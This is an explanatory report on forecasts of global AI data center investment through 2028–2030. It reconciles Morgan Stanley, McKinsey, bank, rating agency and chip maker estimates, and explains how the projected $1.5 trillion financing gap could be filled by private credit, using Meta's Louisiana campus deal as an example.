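# Forecasts of global AI data center investment to 2028–2030 and how it will be financed

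## What do these forecasts count, and how was the $2.9 trillion figure calculated?

A data center is a building that houses computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Businesses use data centers to host websites, keep records and sell computing over the internet. Artificial intelligence (AI) now accounts for most of their growth, and it needs more electricity and more expensive chips than the older uses do. The biggest buyers are the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centers. These are mainly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google) and Meta.

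Banks, consultancies and chip makers have forecast global spending on data centers by 2028 or 2030, and most of their totals lie between about $3 trillion and $7 trillion. At the low end, *Bridging a $1.5tr Data Center Financing Gap* (Patkar, Tyler and colleagues, July 16, 2025), from the investment bank Morgan Stanley, forecast $2.9 trillion of capital expenditure from 2025 through 2028. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, power equipment and servers. In *Who Will Fund AI’s $3 Trillion Ask?*, Sheets (2025), the bank's head of corporate credit research, rounded the figure to $3 trillion and expected large technology companies to cover about half of it from their own cash flows. Morgan Stanley published enough of its yearly figures and unit costs for readers to reconstruct the total.

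### What a data center costs, and who pays

Engineers describe a data center's size by the electric power it can draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW); 1 GW is 1,000 MW. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, compares the draw of a 1 GW site to that of around a million American homes.

The money goes to three things: the building and its cooling, the chips and servers, and the power supply. In *Data Centers*, the Columbia Business School economist Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) priced a modern 200 MW site for training AI at $8.2 billion. The facility costs $2.2 billion, or $11 million per MW. Substations, upgrades to high-voltage lines and the grid connection add $0.4 billion. The computing equipment costs $5.6 billion, about two-thirds of the total, and 70 percent of the equipment spending goes to servers built around GPUs (graphics processing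 units, the chips that do most AI work).

The company that uses a data center may not pay for all of it. In Morgan Stanley's *AI’s $3 Trillion Question* (2026), a panel discussion, the credit analyst Lindsay Tyler described three routes for a company that needs computing. It can build the site and buy everything in it. It can lease a "powered shell", a building with electricity but no computers, and install its own chips. Or it can contract for computing and own nothing. Van Nieuwerburgh describes hyperscalers shifting from building their own sites to renting from landlords such as Equinix and Digital Realty, partly because leasing is faster and partly because the hyperscalers are running short of operating cash. When a hyperscaler leases a shell, the landlord pays for construction. A forecast of hyperscaler capex will therefore miss some data center spending that Morgan Stanley's global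 total includes, since that total covers the physical cost of new sites regardless of who pays.

Who pays for the power supply is less settled. Utilities commonly build the substations and lines and recover the cost through customers' bills, but some regulators now want data centers to pay more of it. According to Fortune (2026), Virginia's State Corporation Commission ordered Dominion Energy on July 31, 2026, to develop a mandatory charge on new or expanding large customers for substations and lines that serve them directly.

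Capex is also different from running cost. Morgan Stanley's $2.9 trillion is an estimate of what it costs to get new data centers open, and it excludes electricity bills. Epoch AI has modeled a typical 1 GW American site and puts its full cost at $8.5 billion a year, with the capital cost spread over the life of each asset. Each dollar spent on servers and networking adds 24 cents a year, compared with 13 cents for each dollar spent on the building, because servers have much shorter lives. Electricity makes up only about $0.6 billion of that annual cost, by a calculation from Epoch AI's inputs.

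### From gigawatts to dollars

Patkar and colleagues start by forecasting electricity use. They expect generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) to use 686 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) worldwide in 2028, up from 29 in 2023. For all data centers, they expect a rise from 370 to 1,235 terawatt-hours. They then convert the totals for all data centers into capacity, which grows from 56 to 188 gigawatts. The conversion implies that data centers draw about 75 percent of their maximum power on average (own calculation).

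The analysts then multiply each year's new capacity by a cost per megawatt, once for the building and once for the chips and servers. They do this separately for AI and for other computing, with building costs that vary by region. They count the whole cost in the year the site opens.

New AI capacity in the United States in 2025 is estimated at 8,065 MW. At $12 million per MW, the buildings cost about $97 billion. Chips and servers add about $138 billion, or roughly $17 million per MW. The total is $235 billion, or about $29 billion per GW of AI data center capacity.

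The $29 billion per GW figure nearly agrees with Epoch AI's 2025 estimate when both are based on a data center's total power. Epoch AI estimated $44 billion per GW, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else, but those gigawatts count only the power that reaches the servers. Cooling and other overheads bring a site's total power to about 1.3 times that amount, and Epoch AI's typical figure per GW of total power is closer to $30 billion. That figure is the fairer comparison because Patkar and colleagues start from all the electricity that data centers use. Anyone comparing costs per gigawatt has to check which power is being counted, since the choice can change the answer by a third.

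Repeating the multiplication for every year, region and type of computing gives these totals:

| Billions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2025–2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings, cooling, networking | 213 | 287 | 359 | 436 | 1,296 |
| Chips and servers | 280 | 377 | 453 | 484 | 1,594 |
| **Total** | **493** | **664** | **813** | **920** | **2,890** |
| *of which AI* | 406 | 565 | 702 | 793 | 2,465 |
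| *of which other computing* | 88 | 99 | 111 | 128 | 425 |

The last column is cumulative spending over four years, and the others are annual. Headlines often omit whether a figure is annual or cumulative. The $2.9 trillion is cumulative, so the figure to compare with a single year of company spending is the $920 billion for 2028. That is close to the roughly $950 billion that all companies in the S&P 500 share index together spent on capex of every kind in 2024.

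The table divides the same money in two ways. By type of asset, about $1.3 trillion goes into buildings and $1.6 trillion into hardware. By use, about $2.5 trillion is for AI and $0.4 trillion for everything else. About $1.6 trillion of the total is for the United States, because the analysts place 55 percent of AI computing there.

Because the model books costs when a site opens and construction takes years, part of the $920 billion under 2028 would be spent in 2026 or 2027. Money that companies spend in 2028 on sites due to open in 2029 or later is not counted at all. While the build-out keeps growing, the model's figure for a given year will therefore tend to be lower than the spending companies report, even if every assumption about capacity and price is right.

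### What the total leaves out

The largest stated omission is power supply. Patkar and colleagues estimate that the extra power infrastructure, which they exclude, would cost at least $300 billion. That would add about a tenth to the total. In Van Nieuwerburgh's 200 MW example, the share is closer to a twentieth, but that includes only substations, line upgrades and the grid connection, not new power plants.

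Replacement chips are a less obvious gap. The formula multiplies *new* capacity by a cost per megawatt, so it leaves out spending to replace old servers with better ones at sites that are already open. This may not matter much over four years, but it would over a longer period, because a building can outlast several generations of chips. At NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), chief financial officer Colette Kress said one planned 4.25 GW campus could support multiple upgrade cycles over 20 years.

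The forecast also assumes that enough electricity will be available, which may be its most fragile premise. It adds up to about 65 GW of new US capacity from 2025 through 2028. Patkar and colleagues estimated that the country might fall about 45 GW short of the power it needed, even after counting sites under construction and spare grid capacity. They listed ways to close the gap: converting bitcoin-mining sites (more than 10 GW), building next to nuclear plants (10 to 25 GW, depending on regulators), new gas-fired plants and on-site fuel cells. They also expected projects that couldn't get power in the United States to go abroad. In the extreme case that none of this happened, the total would drop by about $1.1 trillion (own calculation, at the model's average US cost of $25 million per MW). Patkar and colleagues acknowledged that projections this far out involve "considerable assumptions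 and admittedly some guesswork".

### The assumption that hardware gets cheaper per megawatt

In the model, the cost of AI chips and servers falls 29 percent, from $19.2 million per MW in 2024 to $13.7 million in 2028, though Patkar and colleagues call the decline marginal.

The cost per megawatt is the price of a chip, including its share of the server, divided by the power it draws. A chip that costs $40,000 installed and draws 2 kilowatts costs $20 million per megawatt. If the next generation costs 50% more but draws twice the power, the cost falls to $15 million per megawatt. The analysts based their estimates on the quantities, prices and power needs of more than 35 types of AI chip, and expected the mix to shift toward chips that cost more each but less per megawatt.

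To estimate what spending would have been if the cost per megawatt had stayed at its 2024 level, we need the number of gigawatts added worldwide each year. We can get this by dividing each year's global spending on AI hardware by that year's hardware cost per megawatt. The calculation below assumes that hardware costs the same everywhere as in the United States.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
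| Global AI hardware spending ($bn) | 245 | 337 | 407 | 430 |
| Hardware cost per MW, from US figures ($m) | 17.1 | 16.9 | 15.9 | 13.7 |
| Implied new AI capacity worldwide (GW) | 14.3 | 20.0 | 25.6 | 31.5 |

That makes about 91 GW over four years. Adding 2024 brings the total to 99 GW, which is consistent with the electricity forecast, where the rise in AI's power use between 2023 and 2028 implies about 100 GW of new capacity. At $19.2 million per MW, hardware for the 91 GW would cost about $1.76 trillion instead of $1.42 trillion, raising the forecast by roughly $340 billion, to $3.2 trillion (own calculation). For the United States alone, which requires no assumption about other countries, the difference is $186 billion. Most of the extra cost falls in 2027 and 2028, when the model has the most new capacity and the lowest prices.

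So far the evidence points to higher costs per gigawatt than Patkar and colleagues assumed. They allowed less than $14 billion per gigawatt for all AI hardware in 2028. On the August 2026 call, Kress put NVIDIA's revenue opportunity per gigawatt at roughly $18 billion for its Hopper generation of chips, $25 billion for Blackwell, its successor, and $40 billion for Vera Rubin, which began shipping that month.

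The two sets of numbers are not strictly comparable. Kress was describing what NVIDIA can earn from a customer who buys its full range, including networking equipment, which Morgan Stanley counts with the building. Some buyers also use chips of their own design. But Van Nieuwerburgh's example from March 2026, which does not rely on a seller's account of its own market, also gives a higher cost than Morgan Stanley's. Excluding networking, his computing equipment costs about $24 million per MW of site capacity (own calculation), compared with the roughly $17 million Morgan Stanley assumed for 2026.

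More expensive hardware may not raise total spending in proportion. The calculation above holds the number of gigawatts fixed, but a customer with a fixed budget or a fixed amount of work might order fewer megawatts. NVIDIA says Vera Rubin processes 30 times as much per megawatt as the earlier Blackwell systems. Buyers do not seem to have cut their orders so far. In July 2026 Morgan Stanley raised its capex forecasts for five large companies. *大摩：明年五大云厂资本开支1.2万亿美元、2028年1.4万亿美元，算力翻四倍*, from the Chinese business site TMTPost, lists a rise of about 20 percent in GPU costs and construction times of up to three years among the reasons. By August, in *The long-term opportunity in AI infrastructure stocks* (2026), Morgan Stanley expected the five largest American technology companies alone to spend about $1.4 trillion in 2028, about 50 percent more than its 2025 model had allowed for data centers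 worldwide.

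## Why do other forecasts run from $5 trillion in total to $4 trillion a year?

Morgan Stanley's $2.9 trillion covers the four years to 2028. Most of the larger forecasts run to 2030, and they differ in whose spending they count and what they include. The most confusing difference is that some forecasts give a total over several years and others give an annual figure. McKinsey's *The cost of compute* put worldwide spending at $6.7 trillion over six years. On NVIDIA's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress expected spending on AI infrastructure to reach $3 trillion to $4 trillion a year.

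Goldman Sachs' *Private Markets Are Expected to Have a Growing Role* (2026) gives an estimate for the large technology companies, and investingLive's *AI infrastructure spend on track to rival world's largest economies, Goldman says* (2026) gives the bank's figure for the whole industry. Estrada (2026) reported JPMorgan's forecast in *What bubble?*, and 齐 (2026) reported one from Morgan Stanley's investment management arm in *摩根士丹利：AI数据中心投资2030年或达5万亿美元*. EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible* (2026) includes the rating agency S&P's figure, and Business Journal Daily's *AI boom will drive data center capital expenditures to $1.7T by 2030* reports the forecast of the research firm Dell'Oro.

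| Forecaster, date | Years | Whose spending | What it includes | Trillions of dollars | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, April 2025 | 2025–2030 | All, worldwide | AI data centers and their power supply | 5.2 | Cumulative |
| McKinsey, April 2025 | 2025–2030 | All, worldwide | The same, plus other computing | 6.7 | Cumulative |
| Goldman Sachs, June 2026 | 2025–2030 | Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta | Company capex | 5.3 | Cumulative |
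| Goldman Sachs, June 2026 | Next five years | Whole industry | Data centers, power, computing | 7.6 | Cumulative |
| JPMorgan, June 2026 | Through 2030 | All, worldwide | AI-related capex | 5.5 | Cumulative |
| S&P, September 2026 | 2025–2030 | Those four, Oracle and SpaceX | Data center and AI capex | Over 7 | Cumulative |
| Morgan Stanley Investment Management, October 2026 | To 2030 | All, worldwide | AI data centers and related investment | About 5 | Presumably cumulative |
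| Dell'Oro, 2026 | 2030 | All, worldwide | Data center capex | 1.7 | Annual |
| NVIDIA, May 2026 | End of the decade | All, worldwide | AI infrastructure | 3–4 | Annual |

### McKinsey's two totals and three scenarios

McKinsey's central estimate is $5.2 trillion for AI alone, and other computing adds $1.5 trillion, for a total of $6.7 trillion. The range for AI alone is $3.7 trillion to $7.9 trillion.

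McKinsey starts its forecast from demand for data center capacity. In its central case, which *Data center demands* sets out by year, AI capacity grows from 44 GW in 2025 to 156 GW in 2030, and capacity for other computing grows from 38 to 64 GW. The world adds about 125 GW for AI over the six years, including 13 GW in 2025 and 31 GW in 2030.

| Demand for AI computing | New AI capacity, 2025–2030 (GW) | AI capex ($tn) | Cost per GW (own calculation, $bn) |
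|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 78 | 3.7 | 47 |
| Central | 125 | 5.2 | 42 |
| Accelerated | 205 | 7.9 | 39 |

The constrained case allows for supply shortages, technological disruption and geopolitical trouble. One possible disruption is AI that needs much less computing. McKinsey cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reported cutting training costs about 18-fold and running costs about 36-fold compared with OpenAI's GPT-4o. McKinsey expects developers to use up most such savings by running more experiments and training more models, so efficiency does little to lower its central forecast.

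McKinsey classifies the money by who receives it. About 15 percent goes on land, materials and site development, 25 percent on power generation, transmission, cooling and electrical equipment, and 60 percent on chips and other computing hardware. McKinsey leaves out what data center operators and AI developers spend on software and on designing their own chips, because that spending is hard to separate from research budgets. It therefore says its total is probably too low.

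### Why McKinsey's gigawatt costs $42 billion

The central case works out at about $42 billion per GW of new AI capacity, compared with about $29 billion in Morgan Stanley's model for the United States in 2025. Judging by McKinsey's scenarios, most of the difference probably comes from what each figure covers.

The central case adds 47 GW and $1.5 trillion to the constrained case, and the accelerated case adds another 80 GW and $2.7 trillion. Each extra gigawatt therefore costs $32 billion to $34 billion. At about $33 billion each, the central case's 125 GW would cost a little over $4 trillion, so roughly $1.1 trillion of its total does not depend on how much new capacity opens (own calculation).

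Replacement chips could account for much of that $1.1 trillion. McKinsey counts 44 GW of AI capacity in 2025, and replacing all of its hardware once would cost about $750 billion at the $17 billion per GW that Morgan Stanley assumed (own calculation). Morgan Stanley's model leaves out replacements. Three scenarios are limited evidence, though, and McKinsey may have varied its prices between them.

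Power supply probably accounts for at least half of the remaining difference of $3 billion to $5 billion per GW. Patkar and colleagues estimate that the power infrastructure they left out would cost $300 billion or more, which is between $2 billion and $3 billion per GW in their forecast (own calculation).

The number of years a forecast covers affects its total more than any of these differences. If AI spending stayed at Morgan Stanley's 2028 level for two more years, the bank's $2.5 trillion total for AI would grow to about $4 trillion by 2030 (own calculation).

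### Upward revisions, and a plateau after 2027

Forecasters have been raising their totals. JPMorgan's first estimate, in November 2025, was just over $5 trillion. By June 2026, the bank had raised its estimate from $5.1 trillion to $5.5 trillion, an increase Estrada attributes to more capacity and a shift in financing. Goldman Sachs raised its forecast of spending by large technology companies from $4.5 trillion to $5.3 trillion after they reported first-quarter results in 2026.

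S&P's revision is the largest. iStart's *S&P casts doubt over AI monetisation* reported an earlier S&P forecast of $3 trillion to $4 trillion for 2025 through 2030, about half the September 2026 figure. S&P also now expects the spending sooner. Earlier in 2026, according to The DESK's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells*, it expected five companies to reach $1 trillion a year by 2029. In August, S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecast that six companies would spend more than $1.3 trillion a year by 2027. Adding the sixth company, SpaceX, is not the main reason for the increase, since Kress cited $1.3 trillion in 2027 for the top five hyperscalers alone.

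A higher dollar total can reflect more expensive data centers rather than more of them. On the August 2026 call, Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive, said the cost of a 1 GW data center had doubled in about five years, from $30 billion to $60 billion. At $60 billion, McKinsey's 125 GW would cost $7.5 trillion rather than $5.2 trillion (own calculation). Memory chips account for part of the increase. Kress said their prices had risen more than NVIDIA expected and would rise further in 2027, when NVIDIA's own price increases take effect. Amanda Lynam, Goldman Sachs' chief credit strategist, said estimates of hyperscaler capex were growing much faster than construction.

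Some older totals now look too low. Moody's, another rating agency, projected $3 trillion of global data center investment by 2030 (Energy Central, *Moody's sees $3T in data center spending by 2030*). Analysts now expect spending by hyperscalers alone, counted from 2025, to pass that sum during 2028 (own calculation from the consensus in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*). Morgan Stanley Investment Management's $5 trillion is more recent, but it is a round number from a conference speech by Vishal Khanduja, a head of fixed income there, who said it was still rising. It fits poorly with the parent bank's forecast of $1.4 trillion for five companies in 2028 alone.

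Even after the revisions, most of these totals leave little room for growth once 2027 is over. The consensus that Vanguard charts has hyperscaler capex at about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion in each of the next three years. Taking the spending expected through 2027 out of each total gives a similar picture (own calculations):

- Goldman Sachs' $5.3 trillion leaves about $3 trillion for 2028–2030, or $1 trillion a year, using the consensus for the earlier years.
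- JPMorgan expects hyperscalers to spend $650 billion in 2026 and more than $1.1 trillion in 2027. If its $5.5 trillion starts in 2026, about $1.25 trillion a year remains for everyone in the world.
- S&P's $7 trillion leaves about $1.5 trillion a year for six companies. This is the only one of the three with clear growth, and S&P Global Ratings generally assumes that capex will grow more slowly from 2028.

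History gives some reason to expect a plateau or a decline. In past investment cycles, according to S&P Global (2026), building turned into overshoot once returns on new investment no longer exceeded the cost of financing it, and investment then fell. Khanduja expected at least half of the industry's participants to earn less than their cost of capital over the next five years, according to 齐. But the flat line may also reflect a lack of information, since companies rarely say what they will spend three or four years ahead. A forecast of a plateau after 2025 would have been badly wrong, because hyperscaler capex rose by almost 90 percent in 2026.

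### How NVIDIA's $3 trillion to $4 trillion became annual

NVIDIA's forecast is so much higher partly because its meaning changed. On NVIDIA's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (August 27, 2025), Kress forecast AI infrastructure spending of $3 trillion to $4 trillion "by the end of the decade". Huang described the same sum as an opportunity over the next five years. When the analyst Ben Reitzes asked about it, Huang reasoned that the four largest hyperscalers were already spending $600 billion a year and that the decade had five years left. Multiplying those numbers gives $3 trillion before counting growth or other buyers, so the forecast seems to have been a cumulative total.

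The $600 billion figure was itself imprecise. Kress had used it earlier on the call for cloud companies and other enterprises combined, and Vanguard puts hyperscaler capex in 2025 at $416 billion.

Kress referred to $3 trillion to $4 trillion "in annual AI infrastructure build" on NVIDIA's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) on November 19. Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025) reported this as yearly spending across the industry by the end of the decade. Kress again described the figure as annual in May 2026, citing analysts' forecasts that hyperscaler capex would exceed $1 trillion in 2027 and the spread of AI agents, which use far more computing than chatbots. Neither she nor Huang repeated the figure on the August 2026 call.

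A five-year total of $3 trillion to $4 trillion averages $600 billion to $800 billion a year. If that figure is instead annual spending in 2030, the five-year total is about $10 trillion, assuming spending starts at $1 trillion in 2026 and grows about 37 percent a year to $3.5 trillion in 2030 (own calculation). Either Huang and Kress meant an annual figure all along, or NVIDIA roughly tripled its five-year forecast in three months.

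Other annual estimates for 2030 are much lower than NVIDIA's. Dell'Oro's $1.7 trillion is little more than half of NVIDIA's low end of $3 trillion. Analysts expect hyperscalers to spend about $1.2 trillion that year, so everyone else would have to spend $1.8 trillion to bring the total to $3 trillion. In the quarter NVIDIA reported in November 2026, hyperscalers bought $60 billion of its $108 billion in data center products and other customers bought the rest, according to AlphaSense's *NVIDIA Corp Earnings*. If hyperscalers made up the same share of spending in 2030, the total would be about $2.2 trillion (own calculation).

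Even that is generous, because hyperscalers also install chips of their own design, which NVIDIA's sales don't include, and some of NVIDIA's other customers build capacity that hyperscalers then rent. NVIDIA's forecast can come true only if hyperscaler spending keeps rising well after 2027 or new buyers appear on a huge scale.

### AMD's estimates of the chip market

Lisa Su, chief executive of AMD, NVIDIA's main rival in GPUs, forecasts the total addressable market (TAM), a seller's estimate of all yearly sales in the markets it could serve. Her figures are annual and cover only chips, not land, buildings or power plants.

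AMD's market forecasts have covered different products over time. In October 2024 Su forecast a $500 billion market in 2028 for accelerators, meaning GPUs and other specialized AI chips. AMD's next figure, $1 trillion by 2030, covered data center products more broadly, including general-purpose processors and networking chips. In July 2026 Su put accelerators alone at $1.4 trillion and all computing chips at about $2 trillion. Part of the increase from $500 billion to $1 trillion came from adding products, so it overstates how far she had raised her forecast. The later increase to $1.4 trillion understates the change because that figure covers only accelerators, while the $1 trillion also included other products.

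Comparing this with the other forecasts requires adding the cost of the rest of the data center. According to Huang's August 2026 figures, NVIDIA's equipment accounts for $40 billion of the $60 billion cost of a gigawatt of data center capacity. If accelerators made up the same two-thirds of spending, sales of $1.4 trillion would imply about $2.1 trillion of annual spending on AI data centers (own calculation). The true figure would be somewhat higher, because NVIDIA's $40 billion also includes networking and ordinary processors, so the accelerators' share is smaller than two-thirds. Su's forecast is therefore above Dell'Oro's and probably below NVIDIA's.

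### What the chip makers' record is worth

Both companies benefit when people expect a large market, because high forecasts support their share prices, encourage suppliers to add factories and reassure the lenders who finance their customers. Huang said in August 2026 that he gave suppliers the same outlook for 2027 that he gave investors. By then NVIDIA had also invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI developers, which are among the biggest users of its chips.

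Their shorter-term forecasts have nevertheless tended to be too low. In November 2025 Kress expected $500 billion of revenue from the Blackwell and Rubin generations over 2025 and 2026. By February 2026 NVIDIA expected to exceed that, and in May Kress forecast $1 trillion from 2025 through 2027. In August NVIDIA forecast revenue of $108 billion for the following quarter, plus or minus 2 percent. It then reported $115.8 billion, more than double the revenue of a year earlier, and raised its growth forecast for the next fiscal year, which roughly matches calendar 2027, from 70 to 75 percent.

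Su's estimate of $500 billion for 2028 also still looks plausible. NVIDIA's growth forecast implies annual revenue of about $740 billion. If the product mix stays the same, about $550 billion of that would come from data center computing, excluding networking (own calculation). That figure includes some ordinary processors and whole systems as well as accelerators, but it means NVIDIA alone might reach, a year early, the sales Su expected for the entire accelerator market in 2028.

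This record is good evidence about the next year or two, because NVIDIA already has customers' orders for that period and knows how many chips its suppliers can make. In August 2026 Kress said that supply, not demand, was limiting growth. The record is much weaker evidence about 2030. NVIDIA's commitments to suppliers fall mostly within the first three years, according to Kress, so even the company with the highest forecast has committed relatively little money for the end of the decade.

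## What is the $1.5 trillion financing gap, and why was private credit expected to fill most of it?

Morgan Stanley's financing gap is the part of its $2.9 trillion forecast that it did not expect hyperscalers to pay from their own cash. This part needs outside funding, though that funding is not necessarily in short supply. Patkar and colleagues put the gap at $1.5 trillion and expected private credit to fill about $800 billion of it. Private credit consists of loans from investment funds, insurers and other non-banks that are not traded on public markets.

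### How the sum works

Morgan Stanley's equity analysts expected hyperscalers to generate almost $3 trillion of cash from their operations from 2025 through 2028, and to spend about $1.6 trillion on capex. Patkar and colleagues assumed that the companies would borrow $200 billion of the capex and pay the other $1.4 trillion from cash. Subtracting that $1.4 trillion from the $2.9 trillion forecast for global data center spending leaves the gap of $1.5 trillion.

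The hyperscalers' expected cash was therefore about as large as the total cost of data centers worldwide. The gap arises because the analysts expected about $550 billion of that cash to go to shareholders and about $700 billion to remain for acquisitions or savings. If the hyperscalers had put that $700 billion into data centers and borrowed nothing, the gap would have been only about $600 billion (own calculation).

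The $1.5 trillion estimate could also be too low, because hyperscalers spend some of their capex on things other than data centers, as Patkar and colleagues acknowledge. If a tenth of the $1.4 trillion went to other things, the gap would be $140 billion larger (own calculation).

| Source of money, 2025–2028 | Billions of dollars | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' own cash | 1,400 | Forecast capex minus assumed borrowing |
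| Corporate bonds | 200 | How much hyperscalers would be willing to borrow |
| Securitizations | 150 | Share of new US capacity financed this way |
| Private credit | 800 | 70 percent of the remaining $1,150 billion |
| Other capital | 350 | 30 percent of the remaining $1,150 billion |

Securitization turns a pool of rents, loans or mortgages into bonds sold to investors. "Other capital" covers private equity, venture capital, governments and bank loans. In *How Credit Markets Could Finance AI's Trillion Dollar Gap*, a podcast by Tirupattur and Patkar (2025), Patkar called the $350 billion a "plug".

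The private credit figure is thus a remainder multiplied by an assumed share. At 60 percent it would be $690 billion, and at 80 percent $920 billion (own calculation). The remainder depends heavily on how much hyperscalers build for themselves. If they spent $100 billion more and the global total stayed the same, private credit would supply $70 billion less. If hyperscalers paid for the same capex with bonds instead of cash, the gap would widen but the private credit figure would not change.

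Patkar and colleagues based the 70 percent on the usual split between debt and equity in data center projects. Equity is the owners' money, which absorbs losses first. Lenders commonly lend 70 to 80 percent of a property's value. BlackRock, Microsoft and their partners planned to raise $30 billion of equity for AI infrastructure and borrow enough to bring the total to as much as $100 billion. Private equity firms were also having trouble selling older investments, which made large new equity commitments harder.

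These examples support a high share of debt, but private credit is only one kind of debt. In another of the analysts' examples, a campus in Abilene, Texas, construction loans covered more than 60 percent of the cost. A bank, J.P. Morgan, originated and underwrote those loans, and Morgan Stanley's forecast counts bank lending as other capital, not private credit.

### Why hyperscalers were expected to borrow so little

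Hyperscalers could have borrowed far more than $200 billion. Patkar and colleagues estimated that Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon alone could add more than $500 billion of debt before risking a lower credit rating from S&P. Hyperscalers made up about 20 percent of the S&P 500's value but less than 2 percent of the US market for investment-grade bonds, the publicly traded debt of borrowers that rating agencies consider unlikely to default.

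Such bonds were also the cheapest source of outside money, at about 5 percent a year. Leasing a data center typically cost 7 to 10 percent of its upfront price each year. For a $10 billion site, leasing would cost $200 million to $500 million more a year (own calculation).

The analysts nevertheless expected hyperscalers to favor cash and leases at first. They thought shareholders might mark down companies that borrowed heavily while the returns on AI were uncertain and the equipment could become obsolete. They expected bond sales to speed up once investors could see more revenue from AI. Patkar and colleagues also estimated that the $200 billion would raise technology companies' share of investment-grade debt from 9.6 percent to about 12 percent.

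This was a forecast of what executives would prefer, and their preferences can change in much less time than it takes to build a data center. If hyperscalers decided to borrow and build instead of leasing, their capex would rise and private credit would have less to finance.

### How asset-based finance works

Securitization was also cheap, at about 5.5 percent, but it usually requires a finished building with tenants paying rent. Developers need money much earlier, to buy land and pay for construction. Patkar and colleagues expected asset-based finance, a form of private credit, to provide most of that early money.

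Asset-based finance is lending secured on assets or contracted payments, such as a data center's lease income. A developer puts in some equity, borrows the rest and builds the site. The tenant's rent then repays the loan with interest. If the tenant is a hyperscaler, the developer can borrow on better terms, because a hyperscaler is less likely to default than most developers. The hyperscaler avoids issuing bonds, although rating agencies still add its lease obligations to its debt.

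Lenders negotiate these loans individually, so they can accept collateral that standardized securitizations would exclude. Tirupattur gave the example of a site with only land and access to power. Chips can also serve as collateral. In 2023 and 2024, separate companies set up by CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, borrowed against GPUs from lenders led by Blackstone and Magnetar.

Buildings are better collateral for long loans than chips, which may last only four to eight years. If all $800 billion of private credit went into buildings, it would pay for about 60 percent of the $1.3 trillion that Morgan Stanley expected them to cost (own calculation). That share is very large but not implausible, because hyperscalers typically build only 20 to 45 percent of the capacity they need, according to an estimate from the investment firm Apollo cited by Patkar and colleagues.

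The forecast may count some buildings twice, or put them in the wrong category. A developer can borrow privately during construction and repay that loan with a securitization once the tenant moves in. Both transactions are borrowing, but only the first pays for new construction.

### Where the money would come from

Much of the money in private credit belongs to insurers, pension funds, sovereign wealth funds and wealthy individuals. A life insurer that sells an annuity receives money now and promises payments over many years, so it wants investments with predictable long-term income. Data center leases to hyperscalers can provide that income because they often last 10 years or more. Private loans also tend to pay more than public bonds with similar ratings.

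Insurers had more money to invest because higher interest rates had made fixed annuities attractive to savers. Asset-based finance made up only about 3 percent of their investments, which left room for growth. Pension funds had put most of their private-market money into private equity, where deals had slowed, and were looking for alternatives.

For these reasons, Patkar and colleagues did not expect a financing bottleneck. They compared the $800 billion with the $9 trillion investment-grade bond market because they expected most of the loans to be of similar quality. The sum is much larger relative to the roughly $2 trillion of asset-based finance that non-banks already provided. Data centers alone would have to increase that total by 40 percent in four years (own calculation).

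The main risk the analysts named was a sharp fall in interest rates, particularly in a weak economy. Fixed annuities had attracted little net new money when rates were low before the pandemic, so another fall could leave insurers with less to lend. The analysts thought the risk would grow if rates dropped well below 3 percent. Morgan Stanley's economists expected seven rate cuts in 2026, but they did not expect rates to fall that far.

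Patkar also said on the podcast that slow growth in AI revenue could widen the gap, because hyperscalers might cut their own capex and leave more for credit markets to fund. This assumes that total spending doesn't fall much. Weak revenue would probably reduce the number of data centers companies wanted to build, and make lenders more cautious about funding the ones that remained.

### Meta's Louisiana data center

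Three months after the forecast, Morgan Stanley helped arrange one of the largest deals of this kind, for Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana. It was Meta's exclusive financial adviser and the sole manager of the bond sale. In its research report, the bank warns of possible conflicts of interest. It also says its fixed-income analysts' pay is not linked to particular deals but partly reflects the firm's profits or revenues, including those from capital markets.

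On October 21, 2025, Meta (2025) announced that it had moved land and buildings already under construction into a joint venture with funds run by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm. The funds contributed about $7 billion in cash and took 80 percent of the venture. Meta kept 20 percent and received about $3 billion. The partners agreed to cover about $27 billion of development costs in proportion to their stakes.

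That money pays for buildings, power, cooling and network connections, but not for chips and servers. For a campus of about 2 GW, it comes to $13 billion per GW (own calculation), close to the $12 billion Morgan Stanley assumed for AI buildings in the United States. At Morgan Stanley's $17 billion per GW, the chips and servers would cost another $35 billion, so the deal covers less than half the cost of a working AI data center.

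Most of the outside money came through Beignet Investor LLC, a special-purpose vehicle (a separate company set up to own one project and borrow for it). Beignet issued $27.3 billion of debt, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject*. It sold the bonds privately to the investment manager PIMCO and others. BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of the bonds, which yielded 6.58 percent at issue, according to Fortune's *Meta's $27 billion bet turns AI compute into Wall Street's hottest new investment* (2025).

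The Information, a technology news site, put the total debt and equity at nearly $30 billion. Debt therefore supplied more than 90 percent of the money (own calculation), well above the 70 percent in Morgan Stanley's forecast. The bonds also raised more than Blue Owl's 80 percent share of the construction costs, about $22 billion. Interest may explain much of the difference, since it comes to about $1.8 billion a year (own calculation) and the leases do not start until 2029.

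According to Meta's first-quarter report (Meta, 2026), each lease lasts four years, and Meta can extend it to a total of 20. The initial terms commit Meta to about $12.3 billion of rent, less than half of what the bondholders lent, so the leases alone would be weak security for the bonds.

Meta therefore also guaranteed the campus's value for its first 16 years of operation. If Meta ends or does not renew a lease, and certain other conditions are met, it must pay the amount by which the property's value at that time is below a set threshold. The thresholds total about $28 billion at first and decline over time. For example, if they had fallen to $20 billion and the campus was worth $12 billion, Meta would owe $8 billion.

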